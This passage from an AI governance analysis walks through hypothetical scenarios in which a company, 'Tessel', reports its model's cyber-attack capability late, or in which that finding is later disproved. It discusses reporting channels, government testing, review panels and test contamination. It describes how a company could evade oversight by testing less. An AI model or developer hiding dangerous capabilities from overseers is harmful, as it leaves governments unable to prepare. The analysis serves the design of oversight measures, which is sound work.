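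### If the company reports 30 days late

Tessel now withholds its result and releases the model on day 28, as planned. It reports the result on day 31, 30 days after the deadline, and the official declares an emergency on day 33. By then, users may already have obtained attack code from the model.

The delay came before the official or the committee knew anything, so a faster official or a better committee would hardly help. The official needs another source of information, which could be a protected channel for Tessel's employees or routine access for government testers during training. Penalties for late reports would help too, but a company could avoid having anything to report by testing less, so states would also need to require tests at set stages of training.

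Countries that build no frontier AI can do little before the release, since they can't ask about a model they have never heard of. If one of Tessel's agents entered a country's systems, that country could on its own demand a decision. After the late report, any state could ask the review panel to examine the delay. Governments that buy Tessel's services could also have written a penalty into their contracts, such as the right to suspend the contract at no charge while the company stayed silent.

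A late warning still has some value. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic expected many competitors to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If Tessel's competitors were equally far behind, a warning on day 33 would leave other countries roughly 5 to 11 months to prepare for the competitors' models.

### If the finding proves wrong on day 20

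In this version, Tessel reports on time, and the official declares an emergency on day 3. On day 20, outside testers find that the model's training data contained descriptions of all three flaws. They give the model ten new systems, and it breaks into none. A model that could break into 30% of such systems would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time. If crossing the threshold means succeeding at that rate, the probability that the model has crossed it falls from 30% to about 1%.

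OpenAI had a similar worry about Astra, which scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws. The company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in case the model had seen the answers to the public test. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, so having seen the answers did not explain the result.

The outcome for Tessel depends on who can reopen the case and how soon. If only the official can, they may be too embarrassed to do so, and the measures may stay in force until day 90, at a cost of 4. If Tessel or any state can take the new evidence to the review panel, two-thirds of the panel can reverse the determination at once, at a cost of about 0.9. The panel's first report isn't due until day 30, so the rules must let it meet early when new evidence appears.

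Other countries will have spent time and money on a danger that Tessel's model did not pose. Some of that work remains useful, because updated software also protects against other attackers. Those countries should receive the correction as quickly as they received the alert, with an explanation of what went wrong.

They also have reason to check the correction, since Tessel and its government would both like the finding to be wrong. Experts can disagree about such evidence for months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the dangers of its models, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Reviewers from countries without frontier AI should therefore see the full records of the new test before they vote. They could also ask the testers to include software that banks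 and power companies in their countries use.
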